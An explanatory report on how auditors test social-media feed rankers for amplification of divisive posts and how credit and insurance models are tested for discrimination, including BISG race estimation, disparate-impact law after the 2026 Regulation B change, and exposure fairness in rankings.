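# Auditing recommender systems for harmful ranking incentives

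## How a feed is ranked and what an audit of it asks

A recommender system is software that picks and orders items for a user from a set too large for them to look through. On social media the items are posts, and the ordered list is the feed. Most large platforms order the feed mainly by predicted engagement, where engagement means users' recorded likes, replies, shares and viewing time. The ranking objective is the quantity that engineers build the system to maximise.

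Much of the research on feeds starts from a suspicion that that objective favors arousing posts, which express or provoke strong emotions such as anger or anxiety, and divisive posts, which set social or political groups against each other. Such posts may draw more reactions than calm ones. If they do, a system that orders posts by expected reactions gives them extra attention, and authors who notice this have a reason to write more of them. Both effects are ranking incentives, meaning behavior that the objective rewards in the ranker or in the people who post. An audit tests such a suspicion against evidence about what the system does.

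### From candidate posts to a feed

Platforms are more alike in their basic design than their products suggest. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre at Columbia University, compared five platforms and found the same sequence in each. The system selects an inventory of posts, ranks them, and then assembles a feed based on the ranking and other considerations, such as variety and advertising.

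According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, Facebook starts with everything a user's friends, Pages and groups have shared, minus posts flagged for breaking the rules. A lightweight model cuts this down to about 500 posts, and heavier models predict how the user will respond to each one. The system turns these predictions into a score for each post and sorts the posts by score, with some adjustment to avoid showing several videos in a row. Separate systems supply advertisements and suggested posts from strangers, which join the feed near the end of the process.

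X has published much of its code, so outsiders can trace how it ranks a post. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) uses the version released in 2025 to follow a paying subscriber's reply as it is scored for a viewer who does not follow that subscriber. The reply starts as one of about 1,700 candidates. It must be less than 48 hours old, and the viewer must not have seen it already. The system adds data such as the author's subscriber status and a measure of how well the post matches the viewer's interests. A model then predicts 15 kinds of engagement, and a weighted sum of the predictions gives the base score. Under the code's default settings, the system multiplies this score by 0.75 because the viewer does not follow the author and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, which leaves about 56% of the base score. If X has switched them on, four more filters remove posts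 that its language model, Grok, has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. The remaining posts go into the timeline with advertisements and about twenty other modules.

A post can be missing from a feed for reasons unrelated to its predicted engagement. The system may never have gathered it, or a filter may have removed it. An auditor who sees only the finished feed cannot tell these cases apart.

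### The score

At the centre of the process is a short formula, which X gives in the documentation of its 2026 code:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Each probability comes from a predictor, a model that estimates the probability of one action. The platform chooses the weights. In an example with two posts and only two actions, a viewer has a 0.10 chance of liking post A and a 0.01 chance of replying to it. The same viewer has a 0.04 chance of liking post B and a 0.05 chance of replying to it. A like has a weight of 1.

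| Weight of a reply | Score of A | Score of B | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.110 | 0.090 | A |
| 1.5 | 0.115 | 0.115 | tie |
| 2 | 0.120 | 0.140 | B |
| 10 | 0.200 | 0.540 | B |

B trails A by 0.06 on likes and leads by 0.04 on replies, so B ranks higher once a reply counts for more than 0.06 / 0.04 = 1.5 likes. Real probabilities are usually smaller, but dividing all four by ten would not change this threshold. Neither would multiplying both weights by the same number, because only the ratio between them matters. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describe that ratio as an exchange rate, since enough predicted likes can always make up for missing replies, and vice versa.

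Suppose A is a holiday photo and B is a jibe at a rival party. Nothing in the formula refers to anger or politics, and the platform may have raised the reply weight to encourage conversation, but the jibe still rises because people reply to it. The formula uses replies as a proxy for interest, meaning a variable that stands in for it, but people also reply when they are annoyed.

Li and Gao distinguish between predicting a reply, which is a forecasting task that can be done more or less accurately, and deciding how much a reply is worth, which is a judgment by the platform. The distinction is important for auditing because a feed full of quarrels could come from predictors that overestimate how many replies quarrels get, or from perfect predictors and a high reply weight. In the second case, working on the predictors would not change the feed.

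X's documentation lists blocking, muting and reporting among the predicted actions and gives them negative weights, so they lower a post's score. If the reply weight is 2, B leads A by 0.14 to 0.12. Adding a 0.01 chance that the viewer reports B, with a weight of −3 on reports, lowers B's score to 0.11 and puts A back in the lead. Meta uses more than 100 prediction models to rank posts on Facebook, and some predict things other than recorded actions. Some of these predict whether users would say in a survey that a post was worth their time, and others predict whether a post is "problematic" and should get less distribution.

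The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* gives a practical reason why platforms rely on engagement even though it is a loose stand-in for what people value. A company may want loyal users and advertising revenue over several years, but it has no good way to connect those aims to choosing one post at one moment. Engagement, by contrast, gives feedback on every post in the feed almost at once.

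### Three different questions

People who call a feed biased may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

They may mean that the feed treats groups of people differently. Posts by women might get less exposure (the attention a post can expect from its position) than comparable posts by men, or users of different races might see different job listings. Discrimination law deals with this kind of difference, and to test for it an auditor has to know or guess who belongs to which group.

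People who call a feed biased may mean that it favours a kind of content or that it treats groups of people differently. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) compared what users saw with what they had subscribed to, and found that Twitter amplified emotionally charged and toxic tweets. That result doesn't involve anyone's race or sex. The audit also found that amplification varied with the political leaning of the accounts a user followed, which is closer to a finding about groups, so one dataset can bear on both questions. The answers can still differ, because a feed that amplifies angry posts by men and by women by the same 30% favours anger but may treat the sexes alike.

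Or they may mean that the ranking objective is to blame, a causal claim that is much harder to establish. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* argues that many problems blamed on either users or the algorithm come from the interaction between the two. Even with users' habits held fixed, the cause might lie in how the system gathers candidates, in a filter, or in a predictor, rather than in the weights. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* traces part of the difficulty to vagueness about which of a platform's many models count as "the algorithm".

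Bekavac and Mayer note that studies that observe only a system's outputs can show how it behaves but not why. Reading the code may not explain why either. In the 2025 release, all 30 ranking weights defaulted to zero and the real values were stored elsewhere, so the code showed which actions X predicted but not which ones it rewarded. X did publish ranking weights in August 2026, as Li and Gao note. The direct way to find out why a feed behaves as it does is to change one weight, leave everything else alone and see what happens to the feed. That requires either the platform's cooperation or a convincing simulation of its ranker.

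### Who can be harmed

An audit that checks only for harm to users is too narrow, because ranking also affects people who never open the app. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021), a survey of fairness research on search engines and recommender systems, distinguishes consumers, providers, the subjects of the items and "side stakeholders". In a feed, these are roughly the viewer, the author, the people a post is about and the public.

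A ranked feed can show users posts they would rather not have seen. In an experiment on Twitter (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023), users rated the tweets in their ranked feed slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, than those in a chronological feed, which shows recent posts from followed accounts, newest first. But they rated the political tweets in the ranked feed 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed. A platform that tracked only average satisfaction would have seen an improvement and missed the lower ratings for political tweets.

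Authors compete for the top places in a feed, and those the ranker passes over lose readers and sometimes income. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026), which deals with how recommender systems favour items that are already well known, counts self-censorship among the harms to creators, since they may start to make what the algorithm rewards.

The people a post is about have no say in how it is ranked. The standard example comes from image search, where a query for "CEO" returns too many white men, which reinforces a stereotype about everyone else. In a feed, the equivalent might be a popular post that ridicules immigrants. Viewers enjoy it and the author gains followers, so a survey of viewers or authors would miss the harm to immigrants.

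Harm to the public is the most diffuse kind. The 2021 survey gives the example of navigation apps that send traffic down quiet residential streets, where residents have to put up with the traffic whether or not they use the app. With feeds, the worry is mostly that they increase hostility between political parties or distort people's picture of what the other side believes. An audit that looks at one person's feed at a time can easily miss this harm. The survey recommends that any evaluation state whose harm it is measuring, because different groups call for different metrics.

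### What "amplification" means

Suppose that 10 of every 100 posts in a baseline feed are divisive, and 13 of every 100 in the ranked feed. Amplification is the relative change in the share, 13/10 − 1, or +30%. The absolute change is 3 percentage points. Both figures are useful because a rise from 1 post in 1,000 to 1.3 is also +30%, but hardly any user would notice it.

"Amplification" has no settled meaning outside such definitions. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *Making Amplification Measurable*, found three common readings: a comparison with some other algorithm, distributing a post at all, and showing people things they did not choose. They consider the term too ambiguous to use in law. EU DisinfoLab's *Mapping Algorithmic Amplification* (2025) still found no universal definition, and attributed this to the platforms' unwillingness to define or disclose how their systems work.

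Researchers who compare one feed with another use different measures. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) measures reach, the number of people in a group who encounter a given set of tweets, and compares users who have the ranked feed with a control group. A value of 50% means that people with the ranked feed are 50% more likely to encounter one of the tweets. Reach can rise while the share of divisive posts in a feed stays the same. If ranking keeps people scrolling so that they see 200 posts a day instead of 100, and 20 divisive posts instead of 10, the share is still 10%, but the typical divisive post reaches more people.

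Totals can also mislead. If ten politicians have separate audiences of 100 readers each, and the ranker raises one audience to 400 without changing the others, the group's total audience grows by 30% even though the typical member gains no readers.

*Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024), an audit of X during the US presidential election, uses another comparison. It counts how often an account appears per 1,000 tweets in the timelines of left-leaning monitoring accounts and of politically balanced ones, adds 1 to each figure, and reports the percentage difference from the balanced baseline. Adding 1 keeps the result finite when an account never appears in the baseline, but it also shrinks differences between small counts. For example, 3 appearances against 1 give +100% instead of +200%. An author whom the ranker promoted equally to everybody would score zero. The measure is therefore useful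 for seeing how the feed varies with the viewer's politics, but it doesn't measure the effect of having a ranker.

### Outcome, comparison and standard

An auditor therefore has to decide several things before anyone collects data. Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra (2025), in *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms*, reviewed existing procedures and set out a sequence that starts from a risk scenario, such as a feed making political hostility worse. The auditor then has to define a countable outcome, such as the share of divisive posts among the first 100 that a user sees, with a written rule for what counts as divisive and people or a model to apply it.

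The outcome needs a comparison, because 13 divisive posts in 100 might just reflect what the user's friends write. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, the published version of the Twitter experiment, compared the ranked and chronological feeds collected for the same person at the same time. A browser extension copied the ranked feed while the researchers requested the chronological one from Twitter. This pairing rules out differences between users and between times of day as explanations. The chronological feed still isn't neutral, because it favours whoever posts most often.

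Auditors also have to account for chance. With one sample of 100 posts from each feed, a gap of 3 percentage points is smaller than its standard error, which is about 4.5 points if the posts are independent. With 10,000 posts from each, the standard error falls to roughly 0.45 points, and the same gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. But posts from one user's feed resemble each other, so real audits need more data than this calculation suggests.

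The auditor still has to decide how large an increase counts as failure, which statistics cannot settle. Faced with a 30% increase over the baseline, an auditor could object to any increase, tolerate increases up to a fixed limit, or fail the platform only if another ranking would serve users about as well with fewer divisive posts. These rules can lead to opposite verdicts on the same data, so an auditor who picks the rule after seeing the numbers can reach almost any conclusion. Auditors of credit and insurance models face the same choice, but they have statutes and court rulings to guide them.

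## How credit and insurance models are tested for discrimination

US law recognises two kinds of discrimination by lenders. Disparate treatment means deciding on the basis of a protected trait such as race or sex, for example by setting a higher minimum income for women. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule disproportionately harms a protected group (people who share such a trait), whatever the intent. For example, a bank may refuse every loan under $50,000 without a good reason, and the rule may mostly shut out Black borrowers. For decades regulators applied both ideas under the Fair Housing Act of 1968 and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. The federal credit regulator dropped disparate impact from its rules in July 2026, but the tests lenders developed for it are still the longest-running example of fairness testing on real models.

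*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) describes how a disparate impact case proceeds. The plaintiff first shows that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group. The defendant can then offer a legitimate business justification. The plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, meaning one that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparity. A lender's internal audit follows the same order, with statistical work at each stage. Because every stage compares groups, the audit can't detect a harm that affects all groups equally.

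Little was known about how lenders test their models for discrimination until Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors for *The Fair Lending Model*. Everyone they spoke to at a regulated lender described a team responsible for fair lending. These teams usually begin by reviewing a model's inputs. Some sort variables into red (banned), yellow (needs more analysis) and green (clearly connected to credit) lists. Only the riskiest models, such as those used to approve or price loans, get a full disparate impact analysis.

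### Estimating who belongs to which group

An auditor needs to know applicants' race to compare Black and White applicants. Outside mortgage lending, US lenders rarely hold this data, partly because the law restricts asking for it. Many lenders estimate race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer credit, described the method in a white paper, which lenders took as permission to use it.

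BISG starts from the racial make-up of people with the applicant's surname and updates it with the applicant's address. By Bayes' rule,

P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) / (sum of the same product over all races)

Here P(area | race) is the share of a group's national population that lives in the applicant's area. Suppose there are only two groups, and 40% of people with the applicant's surname are Black and 60% are White. The applicant's area is home to 3 of every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 of every 100,000 White Americans. The products are 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the probability that the applicant is Black is 1.2/(1.2 + 0.6), or 67%.

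A later version, BIFSG, also multiplies each product by the share of that group who have the applicant's first name. If that name is twice as common among White people as among Black people, both products become 1.2, and the estimate drops to 50%.

Both versions assume that names and addresses are unrelated within a racial group, which is only roughly true. For instance, Vietnamese and Chinese surnames both point to an Asian applicant, but people with those surnames tend to live in different places.

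The auditor must also decide whether to assign an applicant with a figure like 67% to the likeliest group or count the applicant as 67% Black and 33% White. The American Academy of Actuaries (2023), in a letter to Colorado's insurance regulator, warned that this choice, and the choice between 2010 and 2020 census data, can change an audit's conclusion. Lenders have no accepted method for estimating most other traits. One engineer told Black, Bogen and colleagues that testing mostly covered race and sex, although the law protects several other groups.

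### Measuring the gap

Suppose a lender approves 60% of White applicants and 45% of Black applicants. The gap is 15 percentage points, and the adverse impact ratio is 45/60 = 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, which US employment regulators wrote into their hiring guidelines in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact. Auditors often use the same threshold as a rule of thumb for models outside hiring, but lending regulators never set their own.

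As with amplification, a ratio can mislead on its own, since approval rates of 6% and 4.5% also give 0.75. A lender that approves 96% of White applicants and 90% of Black applicants has a high ratio of 0.94, but rejects Black applicants two and a half times as often as White applicants.

Auditors therefore also look at the size of the gap and whether it could be due to chance. With 100 applicants in each group, a gap of 15 percentage points is about 2.1 times its standard error, just enough to be statistically significant by the usual standard. The same gap would not be significant with 50 applicants in each group.

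Misclassifying applicants by race biases the result. Suppose that 10% of the applicants BISG labels White are Black, that 20% of those it labels Black are White, and that these errors are unrelated to who gets a loan. If the true approval rates are 60% for White applicants and 45% for Black applicants, the measured rates are 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 45 = 58.5% and 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 60 = 48%. The measured gap shrinks from 15 points to 10.5, and the ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.82, so a lender that should fail the four-fifths test passes it.

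BISG can also overstate a disparity, because its mistakes tend to depend on where people live. Suppose a lender approves 45 of 100 Black applicants. Twenty of the 100 live in mostly White suburbs and are better off than the rest, and 14 of these 20 get loans. If BISG labels all 20 as White, the remaining 80 have an approval rate of 39%. Adding the 20 to a pool of 1,000 White applicants hardly changes the White rate, so the gap grows to about 21 points. An auditor can't tell from the estimates alone whether they overstate or understate the disparity. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025), an audit of an online lending platform, cites research suggesting that in practice estimated race may considerably understate disparities.

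### Controlling for other factors: Colorado's draft rule

A gap in approval rates doesn't prove discrimination, since applicants from different groups may differ in ways that a lender or insurer is allowed to consider. Auditors therefore compare applicants who are alike on a chosen set of factors. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*, a draft rule from 2023, set out an unusually detailed procedure for this. It applied to life insurers that use outside data, such as credit scores, purchasing habits or social media activity, to decide whom to cover and at what price.

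Under the draft, the insurer would first estimate each applicant's race or ethnicity with BIFSG. It would then fit a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × Hispanic + b₂ × Black + b₃ × Asian or Pacific Islander + controls

Here p is the probability of approval. Each group variable equals 1 for members of that group and 0 for everyone else, so the coefficients b₁, b₂ and b₃ compare each group with White applicants. The insurer could control for the type of policy, the amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use.

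If a group's coefficient had a p-value below 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a difference less than 5% of the time, the insurer would convert the coefficient into percentage points. It would test further only if the gap was also 5 points or more. An insurer with a gap of 9 points but a p-value of 0.2, for example, could stop there. A similar test for prices used linear regression and a threshold of 5% above the average premium per $1,000 of cover.

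An insurer that crossed a threshold would have to find the variables responsible. It would fit one model with all its underwriting variables and another that added race, then compare the coefficients. A variable that works partly as a proxy for race should lose some of its weight once race is in the model. If any outside variable's coefficient differed between the two models, the draft treated that variable as unfairly discriminatory and required the insurer to fix the problem.

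For premiums, a textbook formula gives the size of the shift. With a single race variable,

coefficient without race = coefficient with race + γ × δ

where γ is the effect of race on the premium when all the other variables are in the model, and δ is how strongly race varies with the variable under test, given the others. Suppose Black customers pay $0.40 more per $1,000 of cover than similar White customers, and each 100-point drop in credit score raises the chance that a customer is Black by 10 percentage points. The coefficient on a 100-point drop then shifts by 0.40 × 0.1 = $0.04.

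The American Academy of Actuaries objected that adding any variable to a regression tends to change the coefficients already in it, because the model estimates them jointly. The draft set no minimum size for the change, so a difference in the fourth decimal place would count. In logistic regression, coefficients can move even when race is unrelated to the variable under test. The Academy also criticised the reliance on p-values. These shrink as samples grow, so large insurers are more likely to fail, while small ones may have too little data for any conclusion. It asked why the first test did not control for health history, which seems an obvious factor in life insurance.

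The variable test can also be too lenient. As Coots, Bartlett and colleagues point out, if a lender's model ignores race, an auditor who controls for everything in the model will correctly find that race has no further effect. In the formula above, γ is then zero and no coefficient changes. An insurer with a simple linear pricing formula based on credit scores would pass, however strongly those scores correlate with race. This problem and the opposite one raised by the actuaries both come from treating a change in coefficients as a measure of discrimination.

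Colorado regulates how insurers oversee their models, but as of October 2025 it had not adopted this or any other statistical test. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Governance and Risk Management Framework Requirements* took effect for life insurers in November 2023, and an amendment extended the rules to car and health insurers on 15 October 2025. Insurers must keep an inventory of their models, put the board or one of its committees in charge of oversight, and document whatever tests the regulator requires. The division's bulletin *Concerning the Quantitative Testing Reporting Requirement for Life Insurers* (2024), reissued on 22 October 2025, confirmed that no testing rule existed yet. It therefore excused life insurers from describing their tests, but only in the reports due in December 2024 and December 2025.

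### Justifying the gap

A lender can defend a gap by showing that the model meets a legitimate business need. According to Coots and colleagues, the only such need US courts have accepted in lending is judging whether borrowers will repay. A lender can't justify charging one group more by arguing that its members shop around less.

Black, Bogen and colleagues found that in practice the justification is often a memo written with a regulator in mind. It describes the model, its variables and performance, the test results, and any alternatives the lender found and rejected. The amount of testing behind the memo varies. One bank compared a model's predicted default rates with each group's past default rates, and considered the model low-risk if it didn't widen the difference between groups. A lawyer at another firm saw little point in running statistical tests on models that used ordinary credit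 data, because the firm was unsure what it would change as a result.

Coots and colleagues tested creditworthiness directly, using data on 79,251 three-year personal loans that a US online platform made in 2019. The data included every variable in the platform's risk model. They compared profits across groups because, if interest rates match risk, loans to every group should earn about the same return. An unusually high return from one group suggests that the lender is charging that group too much for its risk.

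Default rates would have been a worse guide to discrimination, because they can differ between groups even when a lender applies the same cut-off to everyone. If the cut-off is a 10% risk of default, for example, one group may have a larger share of borrowers just under it, which would raise that group's default rate.

Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men earned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. So Black borrowers and men were getting cheap loans relative to their risk, while women were getting expensive ones. The platform's target returns for Black and male borrowers were among its highest, so it was not deliberately accepting less from them. The gaps remained in a simulation where every approved applicant took the first offer.

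The most likely cause was error in the platform's estimates of risk. The platform withheld its own risk scores, so the researchers trained a model on the same variables. Their model underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and slightly overestimated how often women would. The platform's actual interest rates showed the same pattern, as Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers who paid the same rate.

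Adding race and gender to the model corrected these errors. It would also have lowered Black applicants' approval rate by 3 percentage points and raised their average interest rate by 0.8 points. Women's approval rate would have risen by 1.5 points. But using race or gender this way would be disparate treatment, so the law forbids lenders from using the most direct way to make prices match risk equally well for every group.

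This is strong evidence about one lender's prices, although it relies on race inferred with BISG and gender inferred from first names. It doesn't cover refusals. A lender that turned away Black applicants at random and priced the remaining loans fairly would pass a test based on profits.

### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

Black, Koepke and colleagues argue that lenders can usually reduce a disparity without losing accuracy, though lenders often assume they can't. Their reason is that many models can be equally accurate while making mistakes about different people.

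For example, a lender might have 50 male and 50 female applicants, with 30 in each group who would repay a loan. One model approves all 30 of these men plus 10 men who would default, but only 20 of the 30 women who would repay. It makes 20 mistakes, and the ratio of women's to men's approval rates is 20/40 = 0.5. In each group, another model wrongly refuses five people and wrongly approves five. It also makes 20 mistakes, but it approves 30 men and 30 women, for a ratio of 1.

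Most participants in the interview study described a much narrower search, in which their firms remove one input at a time, retrain the model and check whether the disparity shrinks. One engineer called this an old method that no longer works, and several others doubted that it suited complex models. A few firms train thousands of candidate models with different designs and pick the one with the smallest disparity among those within 1–2% of the original model's performance.

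That tolerance largely determines what the search can find. A former regulator described several companies as "0 change", meaning they accepted no loss of performance. A vendor had dealt with modellers who rejected an alternative that scored 0.49 on a measure of how well a model separates defaulters from other borrowers, because the original scored 0.50. The vendor also said that lenders let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or even 5% before retraining it. Firms that object to a far smaller loss when it would reduce a racial disparity are applying a stricter standard to fairness than to routine maintenance.

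Lenders also restrict the search for less discriminatory models for fear of disparate treatment. Many keep data on race away from the people who build models, and some withhold the test results too. One engineer described being told to change a model without learning what was wrong with it. One bank gave its modellers an automatic bias estimator but limited how often they could run it, because they could have inferred the demographic data from enough runs.

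One disagreement over performance involved Upstart, a company that uses machine learning to assess borrowers and voluntarily let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants than for White ones, then looked for alternatives by trying every subset of the model's inputs and varying its settings. It treated any model within the margin of uncertainty of Upstart's own performance measure as an acceptable substitute, and several models with smaller disparities qualified. Upstart replied that this approach would unacceptably reduce accuracy, and the two sides never agreed on a standard.

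The work took most of two years, even with the company's cooperation. Black, Koepke and colleagues see this as a reason to make companies search before they deploy a model, rather than leave the search to plaintiffs, who usually lack the data and the money. Since the 1970s, courts and agencies have disagreed about who should carry this burden.

Courts would also need a way to judge a proposed alternative. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) shows that scores on existing data aren't enough. A plaintiff could propose a rule that approves exactly those people in the lender's old data who repaid, and everyone who has applied since. This rule is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no disparity on the new, but no lender could use it. The paper concludes that a court has to ask whether an alternative would reasonably be expected to work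 on future applicants, for instance by checking that it isn't much more complicated than the original. The paper also proves that finding a model with a smaller disparity at a given level of performance is computationally intractable in general. In its experiments, though, generating alternatives at random sometimes reduced disparities on fresh data without any loss of performance, so the proof is not a good reason to avoid searching.

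### Changing one person's race

Group comparisons can't show whether a particular applicant would have received a different result if they had been of another race. In a counterfactual audit, auditors try to find this out by changing one attribute, holding the rest fixed and comparing the outputs. Deciding which attributes to hold fixed is difficult.

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, give a formal definition. Let A be the protected trait, X a person's other recorded attributes, U the background factors that nobody observes, and Ŷ the model's prediction. The model is counterfactually fair if, for every outcome y and every other value a′ of the trait,

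P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

The subscript A←a′ means that the auditor sets the trait A to a′ in a causal model, which specifies which variables affect which others. The auditor first infers the likely values of U from what is known about the person, then changes A and recomputes everything that A affects, including the prediction.

One of their examples is car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. Let the preference for red be X = U + A, where U is aggressiveness and A is 1 for members of the group and 0 for others. Accident risk depends only on U. A driver outside the group with U = 2 has X = 2.

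| Price based on | Actual price | Race field flipped, X unchanged | Race changed, X recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| X − A | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Flipping the race field gives the wrong answer for both rules. A price based on X alone overcharges members of the group, but it passes because race isn't one of its inputs. The price based on X − A equals U, so everyone pays only for their aggressiveness, but it fails because it uses race to remove the effect of race on car choice. Leaving race out of a model can therefore create unfairness. An insurer or lender that adopted the fairer rule would still be using race in its decisions, the same legal problem that Coots and colleagues encountered.

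The weakness of the causal approach is that nobody can fully check its causal model against data. The red car example works because its causal relationships are assumed. For a real borrower, an auditor would have to say how race has affected schooling, income, address and credit history, and experts could reasonably disagree about each.

In *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, Popoola and Sheppard (2025) note that changing an applicant's race while keeping the postcode may describe a person who hardly exists in the real population. They instead pair each applicant with a real one from the other group who had the same recorded outcome and the closest finances, measured by variables such as income and credit score. The two applicants may still differ in ways the data do not record, and Popoola and Sheppard do not claim that their pairs are true causal counterfactuals.

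Counterfactual fairness can also conflict with the legal defence of creditworthiness. Suppose prejudiced employers refuse to hire members of one racial group, who then default more often because they have less work. A model that predicts their defaults accurately is not counterfactually fair, because the same people would have had jobs and repaid their loans if they had been of a different race. But a lender could defend the same model in court by arguing that it predicts repayment. The two standards differ on whether a lender should have to correct for discrimination by others.

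### What liability remains after July 2026

Regulation B, which contains the CFPB's rules for applying the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, used to recognise an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. An amended version took effect on 21 July 2026. According to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the new text removes the test and states that the Act does not authorise disparate impact claims. A neutral criterion now breaks the rule only if a lender designs or applies it as a proxy, intending to favour or disadvantage a protected group. The amendment also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, and bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programmes. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to the law firm Orrick's *CFPB finalizes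 amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026).

Disparate treatment in lending is still illegal, and so is the deliberate use of proxies. Mortgage lenders and landlords also still face disparate impact claims, which the Supreme Court upheld under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. *HUD Proposes Rescission of Disparate Impact Rule*, from NCSHA, an association of state housing agencies, describes a federal proposal to withdraw the housing department's rules on these claims and leave the standard to the courts.

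State law can also apply, and some states are expanding it. New Jersey has adopted a disparate impact rule, which mortgage lenders have asked a federal court to strike down (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). California's legislature passed a bill to step up fair-lending enforcement (Place, 2026, *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*).

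The courts decide whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself covers disparate impact, and they had consistently found that it does, as Black, Bogen and colleagues note. Fair housing groups and two companies challenged the new rule in a Washington court in May 2026. They did not ask the court to suspend it in the meantime, and written arguments run until 12 January 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), which says the Supreme Court may well eventually side with the CFPB. Civil rights and community development groups filed a second case in Massachusetts on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

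Enforcement has declined faster than legal liability has narrowed. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the CFPB had stopped using disparate impact in its examinations before the new rule took effect. The Federal Trade Commission ended its enforcement of such claims in August, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026). The decline in enforcement may matter more to auditing than the change in liability. Participants in the interview study said that they tested models and documented their search for alternatives mainly because examiners checked, and that they worried much less about private lawsuits.

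## Applying these tests to the order of posts

Every post that gets past a feed's filters appears somewhere in the order, so an auditor who counted "approved" posts might find no difference between two groups of authors even if one group's posts always came last. To adapt the lending tests, researchers replace the approval rate with exposure. Other steps have to change too, because posts compete with each other for places, while a lender can usually approve every applicant who meets its standard.

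### Exposure in place of approval

Readers pay less attention to a post the further down it appears. A common formula for this decline, borrowed from the evaluation of search engines, gives the post at position j an exposure of

1 / log₂(1 + j)

This is 1 for the first position, 0.63 for the second and 0.5 for the third. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, also allow for rankers that vary the order at random. An item's exposure is then an average over the positions it might take:

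exposure of item i = Σⱼ (probability that i is at position j) × (attention at position j)

The main example is a website that shows employers six candidates for a software job. Each candidate's score is the share of employers who would find them relevant.

| Position | Candidate | Score | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Man | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| 3 | Man | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Woman | 0.79 | 0.43 |
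| 5 | Woman | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| 6 | Woman | 0.77 | 0.36 |

The men's mean score is only 0.03 higher than the women's (0.81 versus 0.78), but the women's mean exposure is 45% lower than the men's (0.39 versus 0.71). (The paper's text gives the shortfall as 30%, which doesn't match its own formula.) The exposure ratio, 0.39/0.71 = 0.55, is far below the four-fifths threshold that auditors use for approval rates. Yet a lender using the same scores with a cut-off of 0.75 would approve all six people, so the approval rates for men and women would be equal.

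The size of the gap depends on the assumed attention curve. If employers looked only at the top three candidates, the women would get no exposure. A platform can estimate the real curve by moving items between positions and recording how users respond. However, *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) cites evidence that items that stand out visually draw more attention than their position predicts. A video that plays automatically halfway down a feed may do the same.

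### How much exposure each group should get

One standard is equal exposure, where both groups have the same mean exposure. In the example, each would get 0.55. Singh and Joachims find the most useful ranking that meets this condition, and their measure of usefulness to employers falls by only 0.4%, from 3.8193 to 3.8031.

The ranking loses little usefulness to the employer only because the scores are so close. If the women's scores were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, equal exposure would still require the same arrangement, and roughly every second candidate on the list would not interest the employer.

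The other main standard is exposure in proportion to merit, which in this example means the relevance score. The men should get 0.81/0.78 times as much exposure as the women. Since total exposure is fixed, the mean is 0.56 for the men and 0.54 for the women. Singh and Joachims call this a "disparate treatment" constraint, but it has little to do with the legal term.

Treating two groups equally can still leave large differences between people within each group. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey of the field, describes a version of the test for individuals, in which an item with at least as much merit as another must not receive more exposure per unit of merit. The first man in the table gets 1/0.82 = 1.22 per unit and the second gets 0.63/0.81 = 0.78, so the order breaks this rule even among the men.

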